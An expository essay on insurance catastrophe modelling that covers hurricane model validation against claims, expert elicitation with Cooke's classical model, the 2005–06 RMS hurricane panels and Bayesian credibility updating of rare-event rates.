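In the test for bias, the average difference between actual and modelled losses was 1.33 times its standard error, giving a p-value of 0.187. The team correctly concludes that there is insufficient evidence of a difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about two and a half times the observed difference, so the data are also consistent with a substantial bias. The team also treats the fact that 51% of actual losses were above the modelled ones as a sign that the model is unbiased. A model could pass that check while badly underestimating the largest losses and slightly overestimating the small ones.

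The 76 pairs also contain less information than 76 independent tests. If the model makes Wilma's winds too weak, it will probably underestimate the losses of every insurer with houses in Wilma's path. If errors within a storm had a correlation of 0.5 and the pairs were spread evenly over ten storms, the formula for correlated regions implies that they would contain as much information as about 18 independent pairs. The standard error would then be larger than the ordinary test assumes, and a bias would be even harder to rule out.

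Only some of the storms in the test are new to the model. In *Validation of a probabilistic model for hurricane insurance loss projections in Florida*, Pinelli, Gurley and colleagues (2008) used claims from the 2004 season both to validate the model and to adjust it. Irma and Michael come closest to an independent test because their claims weren't used to set the damage functions. But the team reports a pooled result for all ten hurricanes, so good agreement on the older storms could hide poor agreement on the newer ones. A stricter test would leave out one hurricane at a time, set the damage functions using the other nine and predict the losses from the one left out, though this would still produce only ten largely independent prediction errors.

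Commercial modellers also report close matches. Moody's RMS (2023) reports that losses from version 23 of its hurricane model were within 3% of its clients' losses for a selection of events, and within 10% of industry losses for hurricanes from 2016 to 2020. These are the vendor's own figures, and if the same losses were used to develop the model, some of the agreement is built in. For floods, Dusseau and Schwalm (2026) found that the three models used to price US federal flood insurance differ from the programme's historical claims by 4%. This supports the average premium but not the models' estimates of rare, extreme losses.

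### Why the rate of the worst storms hardly moves

Suppose claims show that a model underestimates damage by the same proportion at every wind speed, and the correction raises all modelled losses by 30%. In the three-event example, the expected yearly loss rises from $7 million to $9.1 million. But the correction leaves the yearly rate of the largest event at 0.004. If that rate should be 0.008, the true expected yearly loss is $14.3 million.

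The Florida team takes its hurricane rates from weather records, which go back much further than its claims. From 1900 to 2023, 71 hurricanes made landfall in Florida. There were 75 years with none, 30 with one, 16 with two and three with three. The modelled yearly counts are consistent with this record (p = 0.521). But only three of the 71 hurricanes were Category 5, most recently Andrew and Michael. If such storms follow a Poisson distribution, three in 124 years gives a 95% confidence interval for their rate of one every 200 years to one every 14 years.

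Collecting more claims can't narrow that range. If insurers had supplied ten times as many claims from Andrew, the number of Category 5 landfalls would still be three. Modellers have to use longer records, physics or expert judgement instead, as when hurricane scientists gave their views on future landfall rates in 2005 and 2006.

New storms change the estimated rates through the weather record. For the 2025 version of its model, the Florida team added the 2022 and 2023 seasons to the storm record, including Hurricanes Ian, Nicole and Idalia. This raised expected statewide losses before deductibles by 4.2%, although the team left its reference damage functions unchanged. The team left Ian out of the comparison with claims because, more than two and a half years after the hurricane, it still didn't have enough accurate claims data.

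Two modellers can choose different hurricane landfall rates from the same history. Aon, a reinsurance broker, compared two models for the Texas windstorm insurer and found that both had more hurricanes hitting the northern coast than the southern coast, as in the historical record. But one had higher landfall rates across the state as a whole, and claims provide little evidence of which is right.

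### Thunderstorms, wildfires and the speed of feedback

Modellers get much faster feedback from severe thunderstorms, which bring hail, tornadoes and damaging winds. Karen Clark, who now runs another modelling company, KCC, told Global Reinsurance in 2026 that these storms cause claims almost every day in the US. KCC takes in more than 30 gigabytes of weather data a day and maps the hail and wind from each storm. Months later, insurers can compare its estimates with their claims. Clark said modellers can't get this feedback to the same extent with hurricanes and earthquakes.

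The difference in speed can be enormous. Suppose a model is 20% too low on average, and its error for a single storm has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average error over n storms has a standard error of 60/√n percentage points. The bias reaches twice the standard error when

n = (2 × 60 / 20)² = 36

An insurer with claims from 100 separate thunderstorm days a year would collect 36 comparisons in a little over four months. Collecting 36 from Florida hurricanes would take 63 years at the historical average of 0.57 landfalls a year. By then the houses and building codes would have changed, and the modeller would probably have replaced the model several times.

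KCC sells models built around frequent claims feedback, so it has an obvious interest in presenting that feedback as an advantage. The argument is still sound for ordinary thunderstorms. KCC has compared its estimates with claims since 2018, and its archive includes tens of billions of dollars of claims data, according to Mixides (2026), in *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight*, a report on a white paper from the company. Thousands of hail claims can show how roofs respond to hailstones of different sizes, and they can support estimates of how often moderate storms occur. But they provide much less evidence about the tail of a thunderstorm model, such as how often the largest hailstones will fall on the centre of a big city.

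Clark groups wildfire and winter storms with thunderstorms as perils frequent enough to benefit from this feedback. Wildfire claims provide different information, though, because a house that catches fire often burns down completely, so insurers mainly need to know which houses ignite. An analyst can estimate how much a fire-resistant roof or a strip of cleared ground reduces the chance of ignition by comparing burnt houses with surviving neighbours. This comparison also needs the policies without claims, because the surviving houses may never appear in a claims file.

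The largest wildfire losses occur when strong, dry winds drive a fire into a town, as in Los Angeles in January 2025. Embers from each burning house can ignite the next, so an insurer that learned only from fires that burned a few isolated houses could underestimate the spread of fire within a dense neighbourhood. The insurer also needs to know how often such winds blow. KCC uses machine learning to find the weather patterns behind southern California's Santa Ana winds in its atmospheric data, which might improve that estimate. But claims are a poor way to estimate how often the winds will coincide with an ignition upwind of a town.

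### First estimates and later losses

Modellers usually publish an estimate of the insured loss soon after a major storm, before insurers have settled many claims. They already know that the storm happened and roughly where it went, so an accurate estimate is evidence that the wind model, damage functions and insured values are right, but not that the model's probability for such a storm was right.

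Private models predicted losses of between $2 billion and $12 billion from Hurricane Wilma in 2005, as Claims Journal (2006) reported, while the Florida public model produced $7 billion against an actual loss of $6.9 billion. The highest private estimate was six times the lowest, even with the storm's path known. This range is more informative than the public model's close match, because the public model's team first put it into operation in March 2006, about five months after Wilma, and could already have seen much of the loss data. A single close match can also come from errors that happen to cancel.

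The "actual" loss also changes as insurers reopen claims, customers dispute payments and repair prices rise or fall. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Catastrophe Reporting Form* (2026) collects insurers' estimated losses after a hurricane, along with the model and version behind their projections. Without a record of the version, a vendor could revise its model, run it on an old storm and report a close match to a loss that nobody had predicted.

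Version 23 of the Moody's RMS hurricane model drew on about $80 billion of new industry loss data, including losses from Hurricanes Ida in 2021 and Ian in 2022, and on more than $6.5 billion of detailed claims, according to Reinsurance News' *Moody's RMS receives FCHLPM approval for version 23*. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, found that the changes to the damage functions raised modelled losses more than any other change in the update.

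Guy Carpenter also noticed that individual insurers often saw larger increases than Moody's RMS had announced. Moody's RMS had updated its data on the whole market to include more new and better-built houses, which offset part of the increase in modelled damage. The houses an individual insurer covered hadn't become newer, so its results showed the full increase.

### Fitting the last disaster

Claims from a disaster reflect whatever was unusual about it. In the earlier example of 1,000 houses, the insurer paid 38% more than the model predicted. Suppose half of that gap came from rain entering through damaged roofs, and the rain was unusually heavy for a storm with that wind. A modeller who raises the damage function by the full 38% will then overestimate losses from a typical future storm by about 16%.

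Storm surge can cause a similar error. The Florida team left claims from Hurricane Ivan in 2004 out of its validation because they included surge damage. The model covers only wind damage, and a damage function fitted to those claims would have attributed some flood damage to wind.

Claims also depend on the law, so old claims can record past wind damage accurately and still give the wrong cost for the next storm. Two identical roofs can lead to very different payments if one owner sues. When the commission reviewed the model in 2023, it asked the team to explain how the model dealt with litigation and the wider claims environment. The Florida model treats any roof with more than 25% damage as a complete loss, because the state's building code required owners to replace the whole roof. Florida relaxed this rule in 2022 for roofs that already met the 2007 code, but as of June 2025 the model's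 damage functions didn't reflect the change.

The Florida team derives its damage functions from engineering and uses claims to adjust and check them. It avoids fitting the functions too closely to the claims, which vary a lot between storms and insurers. This keeps the quirks of one storm from distorting the model, but it also lets the team dismiss a real error as a quirk. The team would need claims from more storms to tell the two apart.

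Clark argues that frequent updates prevent large jumps in modelled losses, and KCC is moving from a new version every two years to one every year. Thunderstorms produce enough new claims each year to justify annual updates. But Florida usually has at most one hurricane landfall a year, so an annual revision of the hurricane damage functions would often be based on one new storm or none.

### Do AI-generated storms add evidence?

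Modellers can now use fast machine-learning generators to produce far more storms than anyone has observed. Whether these storms count as evidence about extremes depends on the data and assumptions used to build the generator. The same is true of older methods such as the Florida model, which simulates more than 60,000 years of hurricanes by starting from historical storms and randomly varying their paths and strengths.

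With too few simulated years, a county's estimated loss would depend on which storms the computer drew. The Florida team reports that its simulations keep this sampling error below 2.5% of the average loss in every county. But simulating more years doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the historical record. At a rate of three in 124 years, 60,000 simulated years would contain about 1,450 Category 5 landfalls, enough to measure the model's rate to within a few per cent. The range for the real rate would still run from one in 200 years to one in 14.

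An AI generator could do better if it learned something new about the weather. For example, it might learn from storms in other oceans how warm water strengthens a hurricane, and apply this to Florida. The improvement would come from the additional observations and the physics they reveal, so a modeller could get it with a few thousand simulated storms just as well as with a few million. KCC takes this approach to thunderstorms, training systems on tens of thousands of radar images that meteorologists have labelled and comparing the resulting maps of hail and wind with real claims.

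The generator has few or no examples of the most extreme hurricanes to learn from. A modeller could test it by withholding the strongest observed storms from training and checking whether it still produces storms like them. Passing would be evidence that it can extrapolate to plausible extremes. But the modeller could only check whether it produces them at the right rate against the same short record.

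## How expert judgement is elicited and tested

Insurance claims can't be used to determine how often Category 5 hurricanes hit Florida, so modellers usually ask scientists for the single number they have to enter. But experts disagree, and many are overconfident. Structured expert judgement is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probabilities. The best-known version that scores the experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s.

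### Seeds, scores and weights

The analyst writes two lists of questions. The target questions cover what the study aims to estimate, such as the yearly rate of a billion-dollar storm. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows their answers or will soon learn them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give an example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. In a study at the CDC, the US public health agency, experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. Experts are expected to judge how uncertain they are about this figure, not to know it.

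Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers to many seed questions will fall into the four ranges in roughly those proportions.

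The calibration score measures how well they do. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, defines it as follows. Let p₁ to p₄ be the four probabilities, N the number of seeds, and s₁ to s₄ the shares of the true answers that fall in each range. Then

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty range adds nothing, and D is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. For a calibrated expert with many independent seeds, D roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would get a D at least as large as the one observed. With ten seeds, some possible results are:

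| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

The first row shows the best possible score with ten seeds. The last two rows differ by one answer, but the score falls by a factor of seven between them.

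The score is also fairly lenient. In the third row, four of the ten answers lie outside the expert's 90% ranges. A calibrated expert would miss four or more only 1.3% of the time, but the score is 0.10 because it also depends on how evenly the answers split around the median, and this expert's answers split evenly.

An expert can do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, as in the second row, so the model adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of this background range that lie in the expert's four ranges. If the analyst treats all values in the background range as equally likely, the information score for the question is

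I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's overall score is the average across questions. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, and one who answers 30, 40 and 50 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the 90% range roughly doubles the score, whatever the true answer turns out to be.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose these two experts got the results in the third and fourth rows of the table, respectively, with average information scores of 0.56 and 1.15. The products are 0.056 and 0.016, so the first expert gets 78% of the weight despite being about half as informative. With a cut-off of 0.05, the first expert gets all of the weight.

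Cooke includes the cut-off so that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected score only by giving the quantiles they actually believe. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The chosen cut-off often leaves even good experts with no weight.

The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose two equally weighted experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's range but overlaps neither. Averaging the probabilities puts about half the probability on each expert's range. In the CDC study, the average of 48 experts' medians for the salmonella question was 533, while the median of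 their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to weight all experts equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive fish. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. This is a weak test because the weights were chosen to suit those questions.

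For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and scored the combined forecasts on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to performance weights would be about 0.1%. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds, and performance weights did better in 42.

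Critics have tested the method by removing one seed at a time and predicting it from the rest. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights would perform on new seeds, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If heads and tails come up equally often, both experts get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the removed tail is given only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite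 effect. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was worse on the removed toss. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast has about 1% of the likelihood it would have with the full record.

This explains why the critics' test could miss a real advantage. Colson and Cooke also report discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's numbers and those from the standard software. Cooke co-wrote both favourable comparisons, which is a reason for some caution, although the data are public.

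For tail risk, a bigger concern is how forecasts are scored. Colson and Cooke multiplied calibration by information, and on new seeds performance weights beat equal weights because they gave narrower ranges, although their calibration scores were lower. In the 49 studies, performance weights averaged 0.43 for calibration and equal weights averaged 0.54. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither figure is alarming. Narrower ranges suit someone who needs a usable estimate of nitrogen in a river, but an insurer deciding how much capital to hold against a terrible year might prefer wider ones.

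The tests of calibration are also weak. In a study with ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for testing. A calibrated expert has an 81% chance of getting both answers inside their 90% ranges, but an expert whose ranges contain only 60% of answers still has a 36% chance.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly reassigning the answers among the members of each panel. In the real panels, the best experts scored higher and performance varied more than in the shuffled ones. The chance of such a difference arising by luck was less than one in a million. So some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least across the seed questions of a single study.

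### From ordinary seeds to the tail

An insurer estimating its 250-year loss needs the 99.6% quantile of its yearly loss. Seed questions mostly have ordinary answers, and the studies usually test experts at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Success on seed questions may therefore be weak evidence of skill at estimating such extreme quantiles.

The scores are barely sensitive to the tail. An answer just above an expert's 95% quantile counts the same as one a thousand times larger, because the calibration score depends only on which range the answer fell in. Cooke deliberately chose a "tail insensitive" information score, which makes sense for most studies because it stops one extreme number from dominating the score.

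The resulting distribution is a poor guide to the 250-year loss, however, because that figure depends on how far the analyst extends the range beyond the experts' answers. Suppose an expert gives $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion as the three quantiles of next year's loss, and nobody else on the panel goes outside this range. With a uniform background and the usual 10% extension, the background range ends at about $1.1 billion. The model spreads the last 5% of probability evenly between $1 billion and that limit, so the 250-year loss is $1.09 billion and any loss above $1.1 billion has zero probability. If the analyst extends the range by 50% instead, the 250-year loss rises to $1.46 billion, although the expert's answers are the same.

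The analyst can avoid this by asking for the 99.6% quantile directly, but ten seed questions are too few to test the answer. If the expert's quantiles are right, there is a 96% chance that none of the ten true values exceeds them. If therate of exceeding them is really twice as high, that chance is still 92%. Seeing no true value above the quantiles therefore favours the better expert by only 1.04 to 1.

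The evidence from less extreme quantiles is discouraging. Only 140 of the 530 experts had calibration scores above 5%, when about 500 should have if all were calibrated. Overconfidence probably explains most of the failures. With ten seed questions, an expert can't fail just because their ranges are too wide, so those who failed either had too many answers outside their ranges or strongly tended to guess too high or too low. Experts who miss too often at 95% could still be calibrated at 99.6%, but there is little reason to expect it, since they have even less experience of events that rare.

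Defenders of seed questions reasonably reply that giving ranges that are too narrow seems to be a personal habit, judging by the shuffling test, and may well carry over to rarer events. They add that equal weights have no better record in the tail and give influence to experts who have already misjudged their uncertainty on easier questions.

Analysts can also break a tail question into parts with more ordinary answers. To estimate the rate of billion-dollar hurricanes, they can ask experts how many severe hurricanes form each year, what share reach land and how much of the coast is built up. They can use seed questions to test the experts on each part. But the experts also have to judge how the parts combine, and whether a disaster could happen in a way the breakdown leaves out.

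Seed questions about past extremes, such as the highest flood on a foreign river over the last century, would be even closer to the target. The analyst has to choose these questions without looking at the answers. Picking only rivers that had record floods would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the experts who always exaggerate would score best.

On balance, I would treat the seed questions as a screening test, because failing ordinary questions is a good reason to doubt an expert's estimates of the tail, but passing them is only a weak reason to trust those estimates.

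### Discussion instead of scores

Other methods use discussion instead of seed questions. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, the analyst sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their judgements privately and then discuss them with a facilitator. The group then agrees on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

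Discussion can catch errors that no weighting scheme would fix, such as two experts reading a question differently or one not knowing about a relevant dataset. It can also bring experts into agreement without making them more accurate. The classical model at least checks experts against known answers, but Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, partly because good seed questions are hard to find. An analyst can combine the approaches by letting experts discuss the evidence and then scoring their private answers.

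### The hurricane panels of 2005 and 2006

In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, the modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now Moody's RMS) brought four hurricane scientists to a hotel in Bermuda: Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders. RMS had until then based its hurricane rates on the average since 1900, but it now wanted a rate for the next five years because the Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995.

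Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, describe the company's method. RMS supplied storm records, a mediator and an analyst who ran calculations on request, but didn't tell the scientists how their rates would affect modelled losses. Each scientist gave the probability that the landfall rate would exceed various levels, including the averages for 1900–2005 and 1995–2005. RMS turned these probabilities into an expected rate for each scientist and averaged the results:

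| US landfalls per year | Average 1900–2005 | Average 1995–2005 | Panel's rate for 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hurricanes | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Category 3 to 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The panel's rates were about 35% above the long-term average for Category 3 to 5 storms and 20% above it for weaker ones.

RMS tried several ways of averaging, including one that gave more weight to scientists with a narrower spread of opinion. In the classical model, narrow ranges get extra weight only if the expert also does well on the seed questions. Without that condition, favouring narrow ranges rewards overconfidence. The choice of method made little difference here, because all the averages were within a few per cent of each other.

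The scientists' estimates for severe storms differed by less than 5%, even though the rate for 1995 to 2005 was uncertain by about 30% because only about ten such storms had hit the US in that period. The scientists had all looked at the same short record, so their agreement was weak evidence that the rate was right.

RMS checked the panel's estimate of 0.9 severe US landfalls a year with a second calculation. The panel expected 3.9 severe hurricanes a year in the whole Atlantic, and since 1950 about 27% of severe hurricanes had reached the US at that strength. Multiplying the two gives about one severe landfall a year, close to the panel's estimate. But from 1995 to 2003 only about 10% had reached the US at that strength. At that share, 3.9 storms would produce 0.4 landfalls a year, well below the long-term average. The case for a higher rate depended on the share returning to normal, as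 it had in 2004 and 2005.

RMS put the new rates into its model in May 2006. Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reported the change for Florida and the Gulf Coast. The same update used claims from 2004 and 2005 to revise how the model estimates damage. The journalist Paige St. John, in *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model*, calculated that the change in rates created an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and what they needed. Insurers spent years trying to close it by raising premiums and cancelling policies.

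A second panel of seven scientists, three of them from the first panel, met in October 2006. Its results were within 1% or 2% of the first panel's on most measures. Claims Journal reported that after another round in 2007, RMS kept its rates for 2008 to 2012.

No hurricane hit the US in 2006. Four did from 2007 to 2010, none of them Category 3 or stronger. The panel's rates implied about 10.5 landfalls from 2006 to 2010, and the long-term average implied 8.5. In the Poisson model, the chance of four or fewer landfalls is about 2% at the panel's rate and 7% at the long-term average. The result favoured the long-term average over the panel's rate by only about 3 to 1.

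The panel's forecast covered five years, which was too short a period to show whether its rate or the long-term rate was more accurate. Even with no landfalls, the likelihood ratio in favour of the long-term rate would have been only 7.4 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 70 years on average. A modeller could instead test the method by using it to forecast many past five-year periods with only the data available at the time. That works for a statistical formula but not for scientists, because they already know which hurricanes followed.

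RMS had reason to doubt purely statistical forecasts. Lonfat and colleagues cite one from 2000, which gave less than a 3% chance of 15 or more US landfalls over five years, to show how such methods can go wrong when activity shifts. Asking experts was a reasonable response. But the panel's 35% increase was a judgement about a short, noisy record, and an insurer would have been wise to calculate its capital and premiums with and without the increase.

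### Following the pioneers

Seed questions need known answers, but nobody observes the true tail index of a loss distribution. Vansteenberghe (2025), in *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change*, proposes the Pioneer Detection Method, which weights experts without such answers. It is meant for the public authority that supervises insurers to use after a sudden change in the climate. Each insurer estimates the new tail index from its own claims, and those that happen to suffer an extreme loss early learn faster. The method gives weight to insurers whose estimates the others later move toward.

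The supervisor compares each insurer's estimate with the average of the others in two successive periods, and applies three steps:

1. Check whether the gap between the insurer and the others has shrunk. If not, the insurer gets no weight.
2. Check whether the others turned toward the insurer more than the insurer turned toward them. If not, it gets no weight.
3. Otherwise, set the weight to |θ₋ᵢ| / (|θ₋ᵢ| + |θᵢ|), where θᵢ is the angle by which insurer i's estimate changed and θ₋ᵢ is the angle for the average of the others.

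Suppose insurer A's estimate of the tail index moves from 1.5 to 1.45, B's from 2.3 to 1.9 and C's from 2.1 to 1.7. The average of B's and C's estimates falls by 0.4, toward A's, while A's falls by only 0.05, so A gets a weight of nearly 0.9. B and C get no weight because their estimates each moved further than the average of their rivals' did. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives A all the weight, so the supervisor's estimate is 1.45, compared with a simple average of 1.68. In Vansteenberghe's model, where losses start at 1 and follow a power law, using 1.45 instead of 1.68 raises the expected loss from about 2.5 to 3.2.

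Vansteenberghe tested the method in 100,000 simulations with five insurers and a true index of 1.5. The table shows the typical error of other methods as a multiple of the pioneer method's error:

| Period in which the method can be used | Simple average | Median | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.57 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| Fourth | 2.10 | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| Eighth | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.79 |

The advantage is largest at the start, when a supervisor would need it most. But a few very wrong early estimates probably account for much of the simple average's poor performance, since the median does far better. When Vansteenberghe took logarithms of the estimates, which shrinks such outliers, the simple average had the smaller error from the third period on. It also had the smaller error throughout when the losses followed a normal distribution, which has a thin tail.

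The simulated insurers update their estimates correctly and learn from independent losses. Vansteenberghe acknowledges that the method fails if most insurers don't learn, and that it can't correct an error they all share. A supervisor would have to inspect the insurers' data and models to find such an error. It also makes no sense to pool insurers that cover different regions, because each region may have its own tail index.

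The simulations also leave out the fact that real insurers buy models from the same few vendors. Suppose five insurers use the same hurricane model and the vendor raises the model's landfall rates. One insurer installs the update in January and the other four in July. The four insurers' estimates then move toward the first insurer's, and the method identifies the first as a pioneer, although all five estimates come from the same panel of scientists.

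## Combining expert estimates with observed losses

Suppose a panel of scientists has given an insurer a rate of 0.004 for the billion-dollar event in the three-event example. Thirty years later, the insurer has seen no such event or, with bad luck, one. It can use Bayes' theorem to revise the panel's estimate. For each possible rate, the insurer multiplies the probability the experts gave that rate by the probability of the 30-year record at that rate. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

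### Updating the rate of the billion-dollar event

The experts' opinion enters as a prior, the probability distribution held before new data arrive. For event rates, actuaries often choose a gamma distribution, because it keeps the arithmetic simple. It has a shape a and a second parameter b, measured in years, and its density at the rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b. The Poisson probability of k events in n years is proportional to λ^k e^(−nλ), so multiplying the two gives

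λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+n)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and b + n years. The revised estimate is its mean, (a + k)/(b + n). The prior acts as an imaginary record of a events in b years, to which the insurer adds its own.

Now take two panels that both give 0.004 as their best estimate. The unsure panel has a weak prior with a shape of 0.4, worth 100 years of data. It puts a 5% chance on rates above 0.017, or once in 60 years, and another 5% on rates so low that the event would practically never happen. The confident panel has a strong prior with a shape of 4, worth 1,000 years. Its 90% range runs from one event in about 730 years to one in about 130. The smaller events add $3 million a year to the expected loss in every case:

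| Prior | Record | Estimated yearly rate | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None yet | 0.0040 | $7.0 million |
| Weak | 30 years, no event | 0.0031 | $6.1 million |
| Weak | 30 years, one event | 0.0108 | $13.8 million |
| Strong | 30 years, no event | 0.0039 | $6.9 million |
| Strong | 30 years, one event | 0.0049 | $7.9 million |

The same disaster nearly doubles the expected loss under the weak prior and raises it by about 12% under the strong one.

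The revised estimate is also a weighted average of the observed rate and the experts' rate:

(a + k)/(b + n) = Z × k/n + (1 − Z) × a/b, where Z = n/(n + b)

The credibility weight, Z, is the share of the estimate that is based on observed losses. After thirty years, Z is 30/130, or 23%, with the weak prior and 30/1,030, or 3%, with the strong prior. It reaches 50% only after 100 years with the weak prior and 1,000 years with the strong prior.

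American actuaries used a formula like this long before most statisticians accepted Bayesian methods. *Bayes' Gift*, Goldman's history for actuaries, traces it to a 1918 committee under Albert Whitney that had to set premiums for workplace injury insurance, often with very little data on each employer. The committee's formula used the weight n/(n + K), and in the gamma-Poisson model K is b. Arthur Bailey, an actuary who later worked on the same kind of insurance, objected to using an employer's own record alone because many businesses file no claims, and this would put their risk at zero.

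### Why stated confidence matters so much

If m is the experts' best estimate and s is the standard deviation of their prior, then b = m/s². The confident panel's standard deviation is 0.002, so its b is 1,000 years. The unsure panel's standard deviation is about 0.0063, roughly three times as large, so its b is 100 years.

Because the formula squares s, a moderate mistake about confidence has a large effect. Suppose the confident panel should have doubled its standard deviation to 0.004. Its prior would then count as 250 years of data instead of 1,000, and the credibility weight would rise from 3% to 11%. One event in thirty years would give a rate of 0.0071 instead of 0.0049. The best estimate, m, affects the weight less, since doubling it while keeping s at the same percentage of m only halves b.

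So how much the insurer can learn from claims depends more on the experts' stated confidence than on their best estimate. Analysts seldom test that confidence for events this rare, and there is good reason to doubt it, because about three-quarters of the 530 experts in the classical-model studies had poor calibration scores on much more ordinary questions.

The insurer's own record can't settle which panel had the right amount of confidence either. Averaged over the rates each panel considers possible, the chance of thirty years without an event is 90% under the weak prior and 89% under the strong one. The chance of exactly one event is 8.3% under the weak prior and 10.4% under the strong one. Either record leaves the insurer almost as unsure as before, although after an event the two priors give expected losses that differ by $5.9 million a year.

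A weak prior isn't automatically the cautious choice. If the true rate is 0.004, about one insurer in ten will see exactly one event in thirty years. With a weak prior, each of these insurers would nearly double its estimate of the expected loss because of chance alone.

The update also assumes that the experts formed their opinion without using the insurer's record. If the unsure panel had already lowered its estimate because of the thirty quiet years, the insurer would count those years twice.

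### Longley-Cook and the mid-air collisions

Goldman recounts that at a Christmas party in 1954, the head of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, about the chance of two passenger planes colliding in mid-air. Longley-Cook drew on general airline accident data and Bailey's ideas. On 6 January 1955 he replied that the company could reasonably expect "anything from 0 to 4" collisions over the next ten years. He thought the risk was too large to ignore in pricing and considered reinsurance essential.

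Goldman is not quite right that no such collision had ever occurred. Two small airliners had collided over northern France in 1922, killing seven people, and in 1949 a fighter plane hit an airliner near Washington, killing 55. But the US seems to have had no collision between two airliners before Longley-Cook wrote his note. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and in December 1960 another two did so over New York, killing 134.

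Two collisions in ten years is well within his range. But an insurer also pays when an airliner hits a military or private plane. If those are included, scheduled US airline flights had at least five collisions in the same ten years, which is outside the range. Anyone who scores a forecast of a rare event has to define the event, preferably in advance.

A blog post, *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015), applies a modern method to five years without a collision. It treats every yearly collision probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After k collision years out of n, this flat prior gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is one in seven here. For the next ten years, the same prior implies 1.4 collision years on average and a 94% chance of no more than four. This is close to Longley-Cook's range, although it doesn't show that he reasoned this way.

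A flat prior is very pessimistic about rare events, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance, because it starts from an average chance of 50% a year. For the billion-dollar event, thirty years without a loss would lower the estimate only to 1/32, or 3.1%, nearly eight times the panels' figure. A flat prior was tolerable for collisions because they turned out to be fairly common. For much rarer events, the insurer needs a prior that contains real information.

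### An expert prior for extreme rainfall

The same approach works for the size of extreme events. In 1996 the statisticians Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn estimated extreme daily rainfall at one site in south-west England, using a gauge record from 1932 to 1988. The hydrologist Duncan Reed supplied the prior from his knowledge of the region's climate and the site's altitude and average rainfall. He didn't look at the gauge data, so the analysis didn't count the same data twice.

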